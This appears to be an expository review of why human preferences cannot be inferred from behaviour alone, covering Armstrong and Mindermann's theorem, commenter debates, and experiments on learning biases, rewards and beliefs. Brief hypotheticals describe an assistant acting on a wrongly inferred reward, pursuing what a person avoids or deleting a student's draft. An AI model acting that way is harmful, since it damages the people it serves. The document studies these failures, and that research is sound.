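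This matters for another objection to Kokotajlo, from a commenter who argued that if there are N decompositions of similar complexity, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not equal complexity. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory makes it slightly longer, so Occam's razor still favors the original. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah agreed that nobody can separate planner from reward without further assumptions. But he thought some reliance on simplicity or reasonableness is unavoidable, because a planner could always contain a special clause for one particular environment, just as an invisible god might be waiting to turn off the sun tomorrow.

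Any single rival pair that is ten bits longer than the intended pair is 1,024 times less probable, which supports Kokotajlo. But 1,024 such rivals together are as probable as the intended pair.

The negated pair (−p, −R) is harder to dismiss. By Proposition 8, it lies within c bits of the intended pair, whether or not Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. Which pair is shorter may depend on the language. In a language where the negated pair needs two extra minus signs, it may be a little longer, and ten bits would be enough for odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the intended pair. Other languages may favour the negated pair. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language whose basic search routine finds the smallest value, the shortest program for someone's behaviour may be "minimise C", where C is high for whatever the person avoids. Read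 as a planner and a reward function, this is the negated pair, and an assistant that maximised C would pursue everything the person avoids. The razor may therefore strongly favour one sign, possibly only because of how someone designed the language.

Kokotajlo objected that any theory in any field has such an inverted version, so the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless everywhere. In physics, however, it doesn't matter which of the two versions we use, as with the theory of the invisible angels.

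A commenter called Veedrac argued that the equal complexity of the two pairs is a fact about notation. Armstrong discusses this objection in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, and in the comments Veedrac compares preferences with temperature. We can represent temperature by numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither convention is simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Veedrac thinks that happiness and misery also differ objectively, and that an observer who understood minds well enough could learn which is which. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would attribute any specific set of preferences to us. Even if Veedrac is right, the observer would have to understand experience to determine the sign, and a preference for short programs does not provide that understanding.

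### Can't we just ask?

One reader of Kokotajlo's reply suggested that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because an explanation should also fit what people say about their wants, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". This requirement would seem to rule out the pair in which the speaker wants nothing.

But speaking is also behaviour, and the full policy already includes what the person would say in every situation. The greedy pair explains the remark about exercise by assigning a reward of 1 to making it. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, calls such remarks speech acts and compares them to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. To learn preferences from what people say, an observer has to know when they are sincere, exaggerating or wrong about themselves. We judge this using our prior understanding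 of people, which is what the observer was supposed to be acquiring.

Armstrong leaves open whether language could help. In his optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and the algorithm learns from them roughly what a preference is. It can then interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, and use them to improve its understanding. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, and that moral feelings about purity use some of the same mechanisms as disgust. The algorithm would then generalise badly beyond its labelled examples, and greater intelligence would not help, because the categories have no clear boundaries.

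Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences, so the difference might reveal a bias. Martin acknowledged that an observer would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps much less.

### Looking inside the agent

Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give a small example of what such a model could offer. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The five shared cards include two tens and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

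Alice might call because she wants Bob's money, or because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Her decision to call is consistent with both, but her algorithm might distinguish them. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates it from how confidently he behaves and calls if it is below one half.

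This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents Alice's chance of winning. Without the names, the first program computes a number from the cards and calls when that number exceeds one half. If we relabeled the number as the chance that Bob wins, the same code would describe an Alice who wants to lose and badly misreads her cards. A scan of a human brain has no variable names, so the observer would have to work out what each part represents before reading off any preferences.

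Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. With black-box knowledge, we can predict what the agent will do in every situation. White-box knowledge also includes the algorithm that produces this behaviour, but not what its parts mean. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He thinks simplicity is very effective for getting from a black box to a white box, but not for choosing the labels. For example, we could label almost the whole algorithm "action selector" and reduce the preferences to a wire that passes signals along. This is nearly the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because nobody has to specify where one module stops and the next begins.

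One commenter replied that well-chosen modules make programs shorter. A description of a hockey match can be shorter if it separates each team's aim from its methods, because only the aim has to change when the teams switch ends for the second period. This is probably the best reason to think that a search for short programs would discover something like preferences. People also adapt their methods to new circumstances while pursuing the same ends, so a program that represents the ends separately can be shorter. Armstrong answered that the divisions that best compress an agent's behaviour are unlikely to be the ones that best isolate its preferences, but agreed that the question deserves empirical study. The hockey example doesn't settle the question, because the rules already state what counts as a goal. For someone who keeps eating cake, the most useful module for prediction might combine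 a liking for sugar with a weakness for whatever is on display.

### Why people agree about one another

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* offers an account of where these normative assumptions come from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. We take Armstrong's preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can help them get it. He suggests that evolution gave us machinery for empathy that does both jobs by modelling other people on ourselves. This makes a person's preferences seem like plain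 facts about them. For an observer without this machinery, our usual view of people is a complicated theory, much as "Thor is angry" is a more complicated explanation of lightning than electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, without being wrong about any observable fact.

People can agree on most of an interpretation and still argue about the rest, so their agreement about preferences is consistent with the disagreements used to support Conjecture 9. Nearly everyone would reject the three degenerate pairs, for example, but reasonable people differ over the Allais paradox. Someone would have to supply the shared assumptions to a machine that lacked them, and settling the remaining disagreements would require further choices.

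People disagree about how much someone would have to supply. In the comments under Armstrong's post on assigning values to humans, a reader argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The reader proposed collecting examples of things people do and don't do, then scoring each pair of planner and reward function by how well both parts account for the examples, with penalties for complexity. Armstrong replied that excluding any particular bad reward function is easy and takes only about one bit of information. But a great many others remain, and someone who keeps adding constraints until only the intended reward function is left has in effect written it by hand.

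In his own research agenda, Armstrong tries to make the assumptions explicit. He starts from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", and the mental model the person was using when they made them. He then sorts these preferences into levels, since people also have preferences about their preferences, and combines them from the top level down into a single utility function. A sympathetic critic suspected that much of the difficulty lies in the first step. To extract a comparison and the mental model behind it, a machine may already need to interpret people much as they interpret each other.

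## What can be learned once assumptions are added

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and misses it. Most people would say that the student misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality cannot conclude this, because that model treats every mistake as random. An observer who assumes the wrong systematic bias may do even worse. For example, one who assumes that people overvalue immediate rewards would infer that the student enjoys the long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

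*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports the first direct test of whether a machine can learn someone's planner from data. Earlier programs had a particular bias built in, such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about the environment. Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a bias in advance, but they knew from Theorem 1 that they had to assume something.

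Shah et al. (2019) assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. Together with a preference for simple planners, this rules out a planner with a special rule for every task. It does not rule out the negated pair, which reverses both the person's preferences and how the planner acts on them, because that pair fits just as well in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

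Both additions are normative assumptions, and the assumption of near-optimality can be false. For example, the person at the dessert counters does worse by the intended reward than they would by choosing with a coin toss.

### Two ways to train a planner

Shah and colleagues used gridworlds, boards of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put, and sometimes slips sideways. Each board measured 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The planner was a neural network that took maps of the board and the rewards and returned a policy. Its design imitated value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours.

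If the rewards are known, gradient descent (many small adjustments that each reduce the error) can change the weights of such a network until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies. The same method can infer the rewards when the weights are fixed, by changing the reward map until the network's policy matches the observed one.

Algorithm 1 first trains the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. Algorithm 2 receives 8,000 demonstrations and no rewards. It first trains the planner, a neural network, to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together, using the assumption of near-optimality only to set their starting values.

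The demonstrators were simulated too, because the experimenters needed to know the true rewards. One was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, so a small reward nearby could draw them away from a large one. The naive version took the small reward, while the sophisticated version foresaw that it would be tempted and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The others were a myopic agent that saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident agent that underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident agent that overestimated it. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring what fraction of the greatest possible true reward this plan collected, averaged over ten runs.

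### Good predictions from a useless reward

The table gives these scores, averaged over the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new boards with the same rewards but different walls.

| Planner | Reward, without noise | Reward, with noise | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted |
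|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Joint training without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact value iteration | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 25.7% |

The paper's text gives Algorithm 2 a score of 86.2% on the optimal demonstrator, but its table lists that number under a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. The table gives 88.5% for joint training. The scores above are for joint training.

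Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But among demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality did just as well, even though five of those six were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect that a wrong assumption about the demonstrator did little harm in this task. As long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can identify it, and an assistant that goes there and stays will score well. The gains were clearest for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 recovered more than 98% of the reward for each, compared with about 75% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

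Joint training without the near-optimal start predicted actions best, but the reward it inferred was almost useless, as Theorem 1 would lead us to expect. The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so an assistant using this reward apparently behaved much the same whichever demonstrator it had learned from.

Exact value iteration predicted actions worst, but its inferred rewards scored 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. That is true when the exact planner's assumptions are roughly right. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, because it fell to 8.7% on the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident agents.

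### Learning from labelled rewards

If the observer has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, the network came close to the maximum score for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from learning a planner and then inverting it.

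They also proved that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward converges to the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour. Maximising this average gives the best expected result for anyone who has seen only the behaviour. The theorem assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Even then, the best available result may still be poor. If half the people who behave in a certain way want R and the other half want −R, the average reward is zero and the assistant has no reason to do anything.

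The labels can determine the sign when the two groups behave differently. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached for a point systematically displaced from its goal. In the extreme case, this point was the goal's mirror image. An observer who assumed the arm was competent would infer the wrong goal. The trained network did well because the displacement was consistent and could be learned from the labelled examples. In another experiment, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

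The method needs a lot of labels. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a version of the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the result from 78% to 2% of the distance. When the labels did not cover every region the robot might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

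In a simulator, the programmer supplies the labels. It is much less clear where labels for real people would come from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they did not test their methods on human subjects. To check an inferred reward, an experimenter has to know the subject's true reward, which requires having already interpreted the subject's behaviour or statements correctly. A mistaken theory of human bias would then make the labels wrong too, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

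### Using known rewards to find beliefs

In a few settings, what people want is fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could estimate from the serves how each player thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Anderson and colleagues fixed the reward function and learned part of the planner.

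Economists more often want to learn the reward. They commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in every state. Behaviour in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchors supply it. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If the anchors are wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

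They give an extreme example of such a fit. The agent's noise follows the usual Boltzmann form, and the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. An agent that takes cake 80 percent of the time and fruit otherwise gets a reward of −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit. The value of being in any state is then the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, which is log 1, or zero. Since every state has the same value, the agent picks cake 80 percent of the time on immediate reward alone. This is a noisy version of the greedy pair, and it fits any such behaviour.

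An observer who knows an agent's reward and assumes it is competent may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models can fit everything observed so far but lead to opposite choices for the new patients, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can at least rule out some decisions, but in this example the observer can rule out neither treatment.

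### Someone who is still finding out

People often don't know what they like until they have tried it. Someone new to a film service may sample several genres before settling on thrillers, and an observer who assumes they knew their tastes from the start will misread the early choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the learner sees the reward from each choice but the observer sees only the choices.

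They first assumed that the learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by predicting at every step that the learner's previous choice is the best one. The total loss from following these predictions is at most one more than the learner's own total regret. But the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers every time from the start. Perhaps they love thrillers and dislike everything else, or perhaps they like all genres equally. The viewer has no regret in either case, so the observer can never tell which is true, and any estimate of the reward function will stay far from at least one of the two possibilities.

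A learner who keeps making Boltzmann errors reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that this learner's own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, and that the observer knows how noisy the learner is. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and looks for the rewards that would produce those frequencies. If the viewer picks thrillers twice as often as comedies, and the noise parameter is 1, thrillers must be worth log 2 (about 0.69) more than comedies. When the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error also goes to zero. The bound on this error is weak for actions the learner rarely takes, because there are few mistakes to count.

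### When mistakes help and when they mislead

Chan and colleagues had already shown that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B always takes A, whether the difference in value is 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with a noise parameter of 1 takes A about 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose B.

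Systematic biases can also make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with one of four reward functions that differed in how much weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. This gave the observer about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of candidate reward functions. In small random environments, all but one of the biases they tested allowed better inference than full rationality did, when set to a suitable strength.

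All of this requires the observer to have the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model for demonstrators with other biases, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the two rewards are similar in size. The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that learning models of human irrationality is probably easier than making people rational, but by Theorem 1 nobody can learn those models from behaviour alone.

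Theoretical work gives less reason for confidence in approximate models. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022), examines which errors in the assumed model leave the inferred reward usable. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, it shows that a Boltzmann model reliably leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The person at the dessert counters fails this condition whenever cake is in view. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with the results of Chan and colleagues, who averaged over simulated tasks with a limited set of possible rewards. A rough model may work well in most of those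 tasks and still fail badly in another.

### Acting on every reward that fits

An observer who doubts that the data identify a single reward function could avoid choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

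In their illustration, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the observer has to estimate how much she prefers one route past these objects to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback from Alice, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes negative numbers, so the observer still doesn't know which route Alice prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

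If the observer allows every possible planner, the robust policy at the dessert counters is again to toss a coin. Lazzati and Metelli narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming, for example, that a demonstrator loses at most a certain amount of reward through mistakes. Their guarantee holds only if the true reward is still in the set. An observer at the dessert counters who assumed the person loses at most one point would exclude the intended reward, because the person loses two points under it.

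### Changing the person to fit the model

One group has tried to make the assumptions true instead of looking for better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of clips showing behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward from their answers. The usual algorithm assumes that people favour the clip that collects more reward, but they may favour the one that shows better decisions, even if it has collected less so far. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested with human subjects whether they could move people towards one way of answering without changing what those people want.

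Subjects followed the intended model closely when the screen displayed the quantity they were supposed to compare, but computing that quantity requires the true reward, which is what the algorithm is meant to infer. Training the subjects also worked well and doesn't require knowing the true reward. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller and less consistent effects. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked trained subjects to apply what they had learned in a new setting, the subjects no longer followed either model, possibly because the procedure had tired them.
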